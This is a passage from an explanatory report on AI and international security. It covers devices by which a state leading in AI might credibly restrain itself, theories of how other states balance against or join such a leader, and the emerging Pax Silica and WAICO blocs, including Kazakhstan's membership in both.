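No mechanism available today could reliably bind a state once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Checks and penalties that the leader accepts before then could make misuse slower, easier to notice and more damaging to the leader. That may be enough for rivals that are not sure the leader will ever dominate them. Most of the proposals come from Patell and Guest, who wrote about the United States, and several depend on technology that nobody has built.

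The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house buyer bets a third party a large sum that he will not pay more than a certain price. The seller then has to accept that price or lose the sale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) quotes a 1960 passage in which Schelling applied similar reasoning to weapons. He wrote that a country close to a perfect surprise-attack weapon might do well to give it up, if it had some way to do so, because a desperate enemy might otherwise strike while it still could.

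A device meets that condition only if rivals can tell whether it is still in place and breaking it would hurt the leader. Both must remain true after the leader becomes much stronger. Penalties make misuse harmful to the leader. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make misuse very difficult or impossible.

### Laws, oversight and model specifications

The United States could adopt several kinds of restraint without new technology.

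| Device | What would breaking it cost? | Who could check it? | Would it survive the leader's rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Trust in later talks | Rivals, by comparing words with conduct | Poorly, as the leader would need less trust |
| A law requiring Congress to approve a first strike | A constitutional dispute at home | Anyone can read the law, but only Americans can enforce it | Only if Congress stayed independent and learned of the plan in time |
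| Closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | A political scandal, if it came out | A few members of Congress | Only if Congress wanted restraint |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Retraining the model, which is cheap | Anyone can read the document, but few can test the model | Poorly, if the government had its own copy |

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress agrees to let them stay. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities. The Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

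A new law could require the president to consult Congress, or obtain its approval, before a first strike. Patell and Guest use "first strike" to mean an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. The law would need careful wording to cover AI-run cyberattacks, which might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

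Covert action is another gap. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress, or give it afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed deadline, but might still not hear of a fast attack until after it had succeeded.

The Pentagon would probably develop the most alarming AI-derived weapons in special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary secrecy. In some of these programmes, the secretary of defence can limit reports to the heads of a few congressional committees and their senior staff. Patell and Guest suggest removing this power for AI-derived weapons and declaring that the United States would use them only against an aggressor. But new rules might convince Beijing that the weapons were coming, and Chinese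 officials still couldn't see the programmes.

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI system to behave. The developer trains the model to follow it, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. American developers could include a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué it issued with China in 1972. A model that followed this rule would refuse to help subjugate another country.

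Users often find ways around such refusals, and anyone who has a model's parameters can train the refusals away for little money. Patell and Guest therefore propose procedures for changing the specification publicly, auditing any removal of its guarantees, and limiting who has access to unrestricted versions. A determined government could still go ahead, but more officials would have to know about the plan, and any of them might object or leak it.

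Diplomacy restrains a leading state only weakly, but the other devices depend on it because governments have to negotiate them and discuss suspected violations. Regular talks would also help Washington find out whether rivals believed its assurances. Without those talks, an attack might be the first sign that they didn't. Mazarr adds that the United States could show restraint in how it uses each new AI capability. A president could also appoint officials with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, though the next president could replace them.

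All these checks rely mainly on Americans to restrain their own government. They would be most useful against a president acting alone and least useful if Congress and the public also wanted to exploit the advantage.

### AI chips in another country

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips:

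1. The United States installs a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control.
2. Americans continue to use the chips remotely, so the arrangement is not too expensive in normal times.
3. If the United States uses its advantage to threaten a rival's survival, the host country seizes or destroys the chips.

Money would work less well than chips, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely because they remain useful there. Another option is to return the assets a fixed number of years after American AI passes an agreed threshold, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

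The main weakness is again that the penalty may shrink as the leader grows. Suppose 30 of every 100 American chips are abroad, and the United States doubles the number at home each year without sending any more abroad. The share it would lose by breaking its promise falls from 30% to about 18% after one year and 10% after two. The agreement would therefore have to require the United States to keep sending chips abroad.

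If the United States had a decisive advantage, it might also take the chips back by force. But the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time.

Finding a suitable host country for the chips would also be difficult. China would doubt that a close American ally would destroy them, while the United States would worry that a neutral country might seize them on a pretext or let Chinese engineers examine them.

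### Weapons that can fire only in defence

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. In the strictest version, a lock would prevent the weapon from firing unless its sensors and software detected an enemy attack. American nuclear weapons have coded locks that stop anyone from arming them without authorisation, but the government holds those codes. An active shield would have to restrain the government itself.

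Deception is the biggest technical problem. The owner could feed the sensors false signs of an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep it locked. Simpler limits would be harder to cheat. For instance, a missile that switches itself off when it enters a rival's airspace only needs to track its own position. But such a missile could not retaliate against targets there either, so this limit suits weapons meant to protect the owner's own territory.

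Even if the United States limited some weapons to defence, rivals would still worry about the rest, including its existing nuclear arsenal. An effective shield could make those weapons more threatening by protecting the United States from retaliation. Russia and China object to American missile defences for much the same reason, although interceptors cannot destroy cities. Defensive weapons would therefore reassure a rival only if the rival's nuclear weapons could still get through.

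### Automatic penalties

The leading state could arrange to lose important assets automatically if it struck first. If the United States led, for example, a monitoring system that detected an American first strike could cut the power to US military data centres. The United States would then face a penalty even if its voters and allies were unwilling to punish it.

A simple commitment device with a predictable response might convince rivals. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post about how AI systems might make binding agreements with each other, argues that outsiders can understand such a mechanism more easily than they can judge the intentions of a complicated agent.

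False alarms are the main danger of a switch that shuts down American data centres if the United States strikes first. An enemy could fake evidence of a strike, wait for the shutdown, and then attack. The United States could keep an override to protect itself, but it could also use the override to escape the penalty. It might also train new AI systems in data centres that the switch did not control.

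The snapback mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Any party to the deal could report a serious Iranian violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends on the Council could not block the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China called the move invalid. So even a penalty that formally takes effect automatically can depend on other governments to enforce it.

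The Iran nuclear deal did little to bind its strongest member. When the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, it faced no automatic penalty, and Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. A country with a large lead in AI would be in a position more like the United States' than Iran's.

### What rivals would have to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it claims, which means checking how it produced its models and how the models perform in tests. They must also confirm that the country is not doing large-scale AI work it hasn't declared, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

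Confirming that there is no hidden work is harder, because a single secret system could be enough to defeat the agreement, and inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Counting chips helps, but even small errors matter. If a country has a million advanced chips and the count is accurate to within 1%, up to 10,000 could be missing, about five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

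Inspecting AI systems would not settle all of rival states' fears. Patell and Guest point out that a permitted system could help scientists invent a weapon that works without AI, or help build a more dangerous successor. A trained model is also a file that its owner can copy, so inspectors could never be sure that a government had deleted every unrestricted version.

### How far the methods have come

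Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

Governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. The hardware methods need more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around them until that research is done.

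Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each hypothetically had a 40% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, three would detect it about 78% of the time and six about 95%. But the checks may not fail independently, because a small and loyal team might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the spies all at once.

Some researchers want hardware to enforce rules as well as check them. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would use secure devices attached to AI chips to block forbidden work. Two of the idea's main developers and their colleagues estimated in 2025 that the technology might still take several years to develop, according to Patell and Guest.

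Inspectors also need to test a rival's model without learning how to copy it. Harack and colleagues outline a possible method:

1. While a developer trains or runs a model, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that matches the data used but does not reveal it.
2. The developer later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
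3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code and run the inspectors' tests on it.
4. Only the results leave the data centre.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated part of this approach. They showed that organisations could inspect code together and run it on each other's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the security features in the newest AI chips are probably good enough for checking commercial models, but he would not rely on them to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

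Harack and colleagues also estimated which agreements governments could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
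| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These estimates allow for difficult conditions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and developers that spread training over many sites. They are encouraging for an agreement about how countries develop AI, but less so for restraining a country that is already ahead, because the weapons its rivals would fear most are the hardest to check. Governments would therefore do better to agree on limits before anyone has turned the technology into weapons.

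### Keeping military AI recognisable

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for verifying AI agreements. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as a possible guide for AI.

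Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this comparison fails. In their essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they point out that an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's other military forces. AI, however, is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces, and the same system can often serve either. An inspector with enough access to tell military uses from civilian ones would also learn valuable secrets, so Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

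One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, use distinctive hardware or run on separate networks. Rockets offer a precedent. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched spacecraft from above-ground sites, which made the two much easier to tell apart.

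Companies might join to keep government customers. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

Methods that test a model without revealing it would weaken the dead-zone argument if they could withstand attacks by great powers. But for weapons, Harack and colleagues are nearly as pessimistic as Vaynman and Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel would work only if any secret lead were short and being first to AGI did not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries. A cartel might therefore make a lead of a few months less alarming, but it could not restrain a country on the verge of dominance.

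### Offering rivals a share

A leading state could make its success less threatening by giving rivals access to its models, a share of the benefits or a role in controlling the technology. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that rewards tend to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A rival that would lose a yearly payment by attacking has some reason to hold back.

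The leader's promise to keep providing benefits to a rival faces the commitment problem. Suppose the leader provides benefits worth 10 a year. It gains by keeping its promise while the rival can still do more than 10 a year in damage. Once the rival can no longer do much harm, the leader saves 10 a year by breaking the promise. A rival that expects this gains little security from the early benefits.

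Some kinds of sharing are harder to reverse than others. The leader can cut off remote access to a model in minutes, but it can't take back a model that the rival has copied. A copy gives the rival lasting protection, but the rival could also use it for weapons or to overtake the leader. Harack and colleagues think such transfers depend mainly on whether the receiving state can show that it won't use the technology against the sender, so the weaker state would also have to make a credible promise.

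Joint control is more promising because the partners can monitor each other from within. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries, both essential for war, under a common authority in the early 1950s. But West Germany joined only a few years after Germany's total defeat, and France was not giving up a decisive lead.

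A joint AI project would also need a host country, which might take it over. Dividing the chips, staff and model parameters among several countries would make a takeover harder but would probably slow the work. The United States and China would find it easier to agree on such a project while neither was sure of winning.

### Would restraint waste the lead?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, though some Americans would object to spending heavily on a lead in AI and then making concessions to the countries they had beaten. The United States could keep its lead and use it to grow richer and defend itself. It would give up only the ability to threaten a rival's survival, in return for a lower risk of a very destructive war. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning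 a nuclear war.

The exchange makes sense if it reduces the state's expected loss from war by more than the state gives up through restraint. Suppose a device requires the state to give up 2 units of value and lowers the chance of war from 5% to 3%. The device is worth having if the state would lose more than 100 units in a war. If the chance of war is only 1% without the device, then even removing the risk completely for the same 2 units is worthwhile only if the state would lose more than 200 units in a war.

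Burdette and Demelash think the chance of war is low, so at present this reasoning favours modest measures such as talks, better congressional oversight and research on verification. Moving chips abroad or setting up automatic penalties would make sense only if war became much more likely. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that the United States would accept such measures today and say it is far from obvious that the country should.

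The objection is stronger when restraint would weaken the United States against other countries, or when it encourages rivals to ask for more. Patell and Guest recognise that if the United States could bind itself convincingly, adversaries might press it for unreasonable commitments. They suggest concentrating on devices that protect sovereignty and little else.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that international cooperation would be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strict chip controls and very strong protection of its models. But a rival that lost hope of catching up would have less reason to delay acting against the United States.

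## When do other states oppose a leader, and when do they join it?

States usually unite against a leader when it threatens their independence and they have partners strong enough to resist it. They are more likely to side with a leader that offers protection or profit, or one that is too far ahead to oppose. For most countries, another state's lead in AI currently threatens their access to technology more than their survival, which gives them reason to join the leader or hedge. A leader close to a decisive strategic advantage would alarm them much more.

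### Power, threat and profit

Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known modern version of balance-of-power theory in 1979. He argued that states put security first because no higher authority protects them, and that they prefer to join the weaker of two coalitions because the stronger one could dominate them after winning. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. If the United States pulled far ahead in AI, we would expect from Waltz's theory that China would race to catch up and other countries would move towards China.

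Power alone explains Cold War alliances poorly, because Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States, the stronger superpower. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) argued that states balance against threats. How threatening a state looks depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. The Soviet Union had a smaller economy than the United States, but it had a huge army within reach of Western Europe.

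Walt tested his theory on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states usually allied against those that threatened them. He expected exceptions if a state was too weak to affect the outcome, had no allies available, or faced a war that one side had almost won.

On this theory, the same lead in AI would produce different reactions in different places. A Chinese lead would probably worry Japan and India more than Brazil, because better AI would strengthen Chinese forces that are already near them. Distance offers less protection against cyberattacks, so a lead in cyber skills could alarm countries far away.

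Walt studied only states that faced a serious external threat. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this leaves out states that join the stronger side because they want something. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had almost won, mainly to gain from the victory rather than to protect itself from Germany. Stalin joined the war against Japan in 1945 largely for similar reasons. For Schweller, states balance to avoid losses and usually bandwagon to make gains, so a state may bandwagon without facing any threat.

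Schweller's criticism of Walt's choice of cases is fair, and it matters for AI because the leader will have a lot to offer states that join it. But Schweller relies on historical examples, which show that states sometimes bandwagon for profit but not how often.

Rewards may also win less loyalty than a leader hopes. Walt concluded that superpower aid to the Middle East had little effect on alliances by itself. But governments there could often turn to the other superpower, while a country that can get the best AI from only one supplier has less choice.

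Schweller describes Deborah Larson's argument that weak governments sometimes side with a strong power to keep control at home, because that power can give them money and stop supporting their opponents. A government that fears its own citizens might similarly accept dependence on a foreign supplier of AI surveillance.

### A lead too large to oppose

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many scholars expected other countries to unite against the United States. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that a world with one superpower could be lasting and peaceful. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

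The United States led in every major kind of power, so a rival coalition would have needed many members who agreed on what to do. Oceans also separated the United States from the other great powers, so a state in Europe or Asia that armed itself to challenge Washington would have frightened its own neighbours first.

Wohlforth was right that no broad military alliance would soon form against the United States. Even when France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they used diplomacy. But the lack of a hostile alliance did not preserve the American lead, because China greatly narrowed the gap by building up its own economy and armed forces.

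A lead of six or seven months in AI is not the kind of dominance Wohlforth described. Together, these theories suggest that other states would oppose a leader most strongly when its lead was dangerous enough to give them a reason to unite but small enough for them to overcome.

### Five centuries of alliances

The largest tests of these theories cover the alliances of the great powers since about 1500. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared coalitions against the leading land power in Europe with coalitions against the leading sea power in the wider world. Great powers often united against the European leader but much less often against the sea power. As sea power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state became rarer and smaller. Great powers also formed more alliances with the leading sea power than against it, and those alliances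 were larger.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, reported that even on land, great powers balanced systematically only against states that came close to dominating Europe, not against weaker leaders.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, seize territory and remove a government. Leading sea powers, such as the Netherlands in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, had smaller armies and wanted trade more than European land. Other great powers sided with these sea powers to get help against a dangerous neighbour, to benefit from their economies, or to share the gains of an expected victory.

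Geography may explain part of this result. Water separated Britain and the United States from most other great powers, and this distance may have done as much as their reliance on navies to reassure other states. A count of alliances also leaves out internal balancing (a state building up its own strength), which has been China's main response to American power.

Sea powers could still provoke opposition by interfering with other countries' trade. During the American War of Independence, British warships stopped neutral merchant ships and seized cargoes bound for Britain's enemies. In 1780, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed the League of Armed Neutrality to protect their shipping, and several other states later joined. These states objected to Britain's control over their access to markets, though they did not fear a British invasion.

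An AI leader that mainly sells models and chips resembles a sea power. By this comparison, most countries would work with it as long as it didn't restrict their access. An AI system that could disable another country's defences would be more like a large army on that country's border.

### Why coalitions fail to form

States that fear the same leader may still fail to unite against it, because each would rather leave the others to oppose it. Political scientists call this buck-passing. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, France's foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. Neither country used force. In ancient China, the six rivals of the state of Qin repeatedly formed alliances against it and let them collapse, and Qin had conquered all six by 221 BC.

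Allies can also make the opposite mistake, known as chain-ganging, and follow a reckless partner into war because they need that partner for their own security. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary partly because Austria-Hungary's defeat would have left Germany without a major ally in the middle of Europe.

In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) asked why the European powers made the mistake of following reckless allies into the First World War, but made the opposite mistake of leaving others to resist Germany before the Second. They argue that governments believed attack was easier before the first war and defence was easier before the second.

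In 1914 most governments expected quick and decisive offensives, so they thought an ally could be beaten within weeks and needed help at once. By the late 1930s, leaders remembered the trenches and expected any attack to stall, so they thought they could wait while others fought. Both beliefs were nearly the opposite of the truth, since defence was strong in 1914 and attack was much easier by 1939.

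Christensen and Snyder built their explanation around these two wars, so the wars are a weak test of it. Schweller adds that their explanation leaves out the choices of several states that wanted to change the existing order, including Italy and Japan. Still, reactions to an AI lead may depend on how fast governments think it will turn into military power. If they expect that to take years, many will leave it to others to oppose the leader. If they expect a sudden breakthrough, they may commit themselves to an ally too early and too firmly.

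Waltz thought that in a world with two superpowers, states were less likely to make the mistake of following an ally into war or of leaving a threat for others to handle. Neither superpower needs its small allies to survive, and neither can rely on another state to oppose its rival. In AI, only China's capabilities are close to those of the United States, so Beijing can't expect anyone else to match American models. But a middle power worried about American dominance can leave the expensive work of opposing the United States to China.

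In 1984, Glenn Snyder (not the Snyder of the 1990 article) described two risks a state takes when it joins an alliance. Its ally may fail to help it (abandonment) or may drag it into a dispute it doesn't care about (entrapment). Steps that reduce one risk often increase the other.

France faced this choice after its 1911 crisis with Germany over Morocco, in which Russia gave it only half-hearted support. French leaders decided that abandonment was the greater danger. In late 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". Some French officials even preferred that a war start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to fight.

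A country allied with an AI leader would worry that the leader might withdraw its best models when its priorities changed, or demand that the ally join export controls that would hurt the ally's trade with China. Hosting the leader's data centres would give the leader a reason to protect the country, but would also give the leader's rivals a reason to sabotage or attack targets there.

### A middle power's choice

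Suppose a middle power's banks, hospitals and ministries depend on the leader's models, and its data centres use the leader's chips. The country fears that the leader will one day threaten to cut off its access unless it drops its tax on foreign technology companies. Full access is worth 10 a year to the country. This number and the others in the table are illustrative.

| Choice | Payoff if the leader does not coerce it | Payoff if the leader does |
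|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning: rely entirely on the leader | 10 | 0 |
| Hedging: use the leader's technology, but spend 2 a year on spare chips, open-weight models and a supplier in the other camp | 8 | 5 |
| Balancing: build AI with other countries instead | 6 with enough partners, 2 without | The same |

If *p* is the chance of coercion in a given year, bandwagoning is worth 10 − 10*p* on average and hedging is worth 8 − 3*p*. The middle power does better by bandwagoning if *p* is below about 29% and by hedging if *p* is higher. If *p* is above about 67% and the middle power is certain of its partners, it does better by balancing.

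But if the middle power sees only a 50% chance that enough partners will join, balancing is worth 4, which is less than hedging is worth even when coercion is certain. With these payoffs, balancing can be the best choice only if the middle power is more than 75% sure that enough partners will join. A group of countries could therefore all prefer a working coalition and still each decide to hedge.

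Changing one fact at a time shows what could tip the decision:

- **The leader's behaviour.** If the leader threatens another customer, the middle power might raise its estimate of *p* from 20% to 40%. It would then switch from bandwagoning to hedging.
- **Rewards.** If the leader offers an extra 1 a year to countries that use only its technology, bandwagoning is the better choice up to a *p* of about 43%.
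- **A dangerous neighbour.** Suppose the leader also provides military protection, worth 3 a year to a full ally and 1 to a country that hedges. Bandwagoning is then better than hedging up to about 57%.
- **Better open-weight models.** If these cut the cost of hedging from 2 to 1, hedging becomes better than bandwagoning at about 14%. It is also worth at least 6 whatever the leader does, so there is no longer any reason to join a coalition, unless the same models make the coalition's AI better too.
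- **The size of the lead.** If the leader is so far ahead that even a full coalition's AI is worth only 4 a year, balancing never makes sense.

All these results assume that the middle power can lose only the benefits of AI. Suppose instead that coercion would end its independence, an outcome it values at −100, and that only a coalition with enough partners could protect it. If it is certain of its partners, it should balance once *p* is above about 4%. If it has only a 50% chance of finding enough partners, it should still balance once *p* is above about 10%. This is why a threat to survival can unite countries that would tolerate considerable economic pressure.

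In the model, *p* is fixed, but hedging may lower it, since a leader gains less by threatening a country that has an alternative. Lithuania once bought all its natural gas from Russia's Gazprom. It then arranged for a floating terminal that could receive gas by ship, and in 2014, a few months before the terminal opened, Gazprom cut its price by about a fifth. The terminal's high running costs offset some of that discount, but the terminal improved Lithuania's position before it had delivered any gas.

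A leader that wants other countries to depend on it has a reason to make coercion look unlikely, and reassuring customers may be as useful to it as reassuring rivals.

### How AI differs from armies

An army usually needs weeks to prepare an invasion, and its neighbours can often see the preparations. A leader may cut off remote access to its models without warning, but chips that a country already owns keep working. If the country normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year, a chip embargo leaves it with 80% of them after one year and 40% after three. A middle power has time to find another supplier if it owns its chips and can run open-weight models on them, but not if it rents everything from the leader.

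If the leader cuts off one country, the others will see that it could do the same to them. The leader might win the dispute over the tax but find that several customers had started to reduce their dependence on it. The threat is most valuable to the leader while it remains unused, much as Britain met less opposition to its control of the sea lanes when it left neutral ships alone.

A coalition member can share an AI model and keep the original, whereas soldiers it sends to an ally are no longer available at home. One member with a good model could therefore supply the whole coalition. This makes buck-passing more tempting, because each member would prefer to wait for another to pay for the training. A member that changes sides can also take a copy of the model with it.

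States can also pool troops more effectively than they can pool AI models. Five countries with 100,000 soldiers each have 500,000 between them, but if each has trained a model of the same quality, using the five models together will seldom match a much better one.

The computing power of a coalition's members adds up only if they combine it before training starts. Suppose the leader trains its best model with 100 units of computing power and each of five coalition members has 15. Separately, each member can train a model with 15 units, while together they can use up to 75. But they must first agree on where to put the chips, who will pay and who will control the finished model.

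Military coalitions have often formed after a war began. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies within weeks of the German invasion in June 1941 and could fight immediately with the armies they already had. An AI coalition formed during a crisis could pool its data centres to run more copies of its best model, for instance to search its members' networks for flaws, but it would need months to train a better model.

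## Which blocs have formed around AI?

Two blocs have formed around AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of mostly friendly countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. China started the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), most of whose members are in Asia and Africa. So far, neither bloc binds its members tightly, and some governments work with both. A third bloc, made up of middle powers, is only a proposal.

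### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The new signatories included India, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and the European Commission, which signed for the EU. Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, endorses the declaration and takes part without signing it.

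Governments that sign say they will reduce their exposure to economic pressure and keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands. China is the obvious concern, and the Korea Times (2025) reported at the launch that Washington wanted to counter Chinese control of critical minerals.

The Pax Silica declaration is not a treaty. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, a guide for Philippine readers, calls it an expression of serious intent. Members can take part in joint investments in AI projects. Washington has announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama, and the Philippines plans an industrial hub under the Pax Silica name. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

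At a second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

Most recently, the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed to work together to protect the ports, networks and power systems behind AI supply chains, as well as technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a real military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also resolved to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and AI security. But they promised only to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country still decides what to restrict.

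Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed alongside the United States, but no EU country did. The text uses Trump's term "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African states. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not a UN body.

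China's official account, carried in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep the technology beneficial, safe and fair. The account mentions no specific duties, such as buying Chinese technology or avoiding American suppliers.

The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He has also promoted China's open-weight models as an alternative to American ones. The models are probably more useful to most members than anything in the agreement, though a country can download them without joining. China may also share less in future. In August, Reuters reported in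 an article carried by The Jerusalem Post that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025, Washington | July 2026, Shanghai |
| Members | 25 signatories by August 2026 | 29 founding members |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Agreement creating an international organisation |
| What members promise | To secure supply chains and protect sensitive technology | To cooperate on developing and governing AI |
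| What members hope to receive | Investment, closer ties with American companies | Training, a say in AI standards |
| Can members join the other bloc? | The US State Department objects | China presents WAICO as open to all |

WAICO has the firmer legal form, but the United States asks for more loyalty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, attributes the difference to Washington already having a network of allies, while Beijing has to win over third countries. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him calling undecided countries "swing countries".

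### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. In late October RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, said that no other country belonged to both. (The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) had listed Qatar as a WAICO founder, which would make it a second case, but Reuters also counted only Kazakhstan.)

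Kazakhstan's government wants AI to become an export industry, because oil makes up about half of the country's exports. It needs foreign technology for this, and the most important part is American. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The two main Kazakh-language models are built on models that Meta published. Firebird, an American data-centre developer, plans a $10 billion complex with 100,000 AI chips in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz.

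China borders Kazakhstan and is a large investor there. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. WAICO also offers Kazakhstan a chance to influence AI rules, which Madiyev named among the things countries now compete for. Kazakhstan has proposed hosting the organisation's first meeting and a regional office. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and said no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

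Washington objected. Reuters obtained an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. In it, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. In August, Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether it might change first. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported pushback from Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

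By October the State Department was saying publicly that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives" that promote a competing vision. This wording is slightly looser than the draft, which ruled out membership itself. Kazakhstan could perhaps stay in WAICO as a quiet member, but hosting the organization's first meeting would very likely count as substantive engagement.

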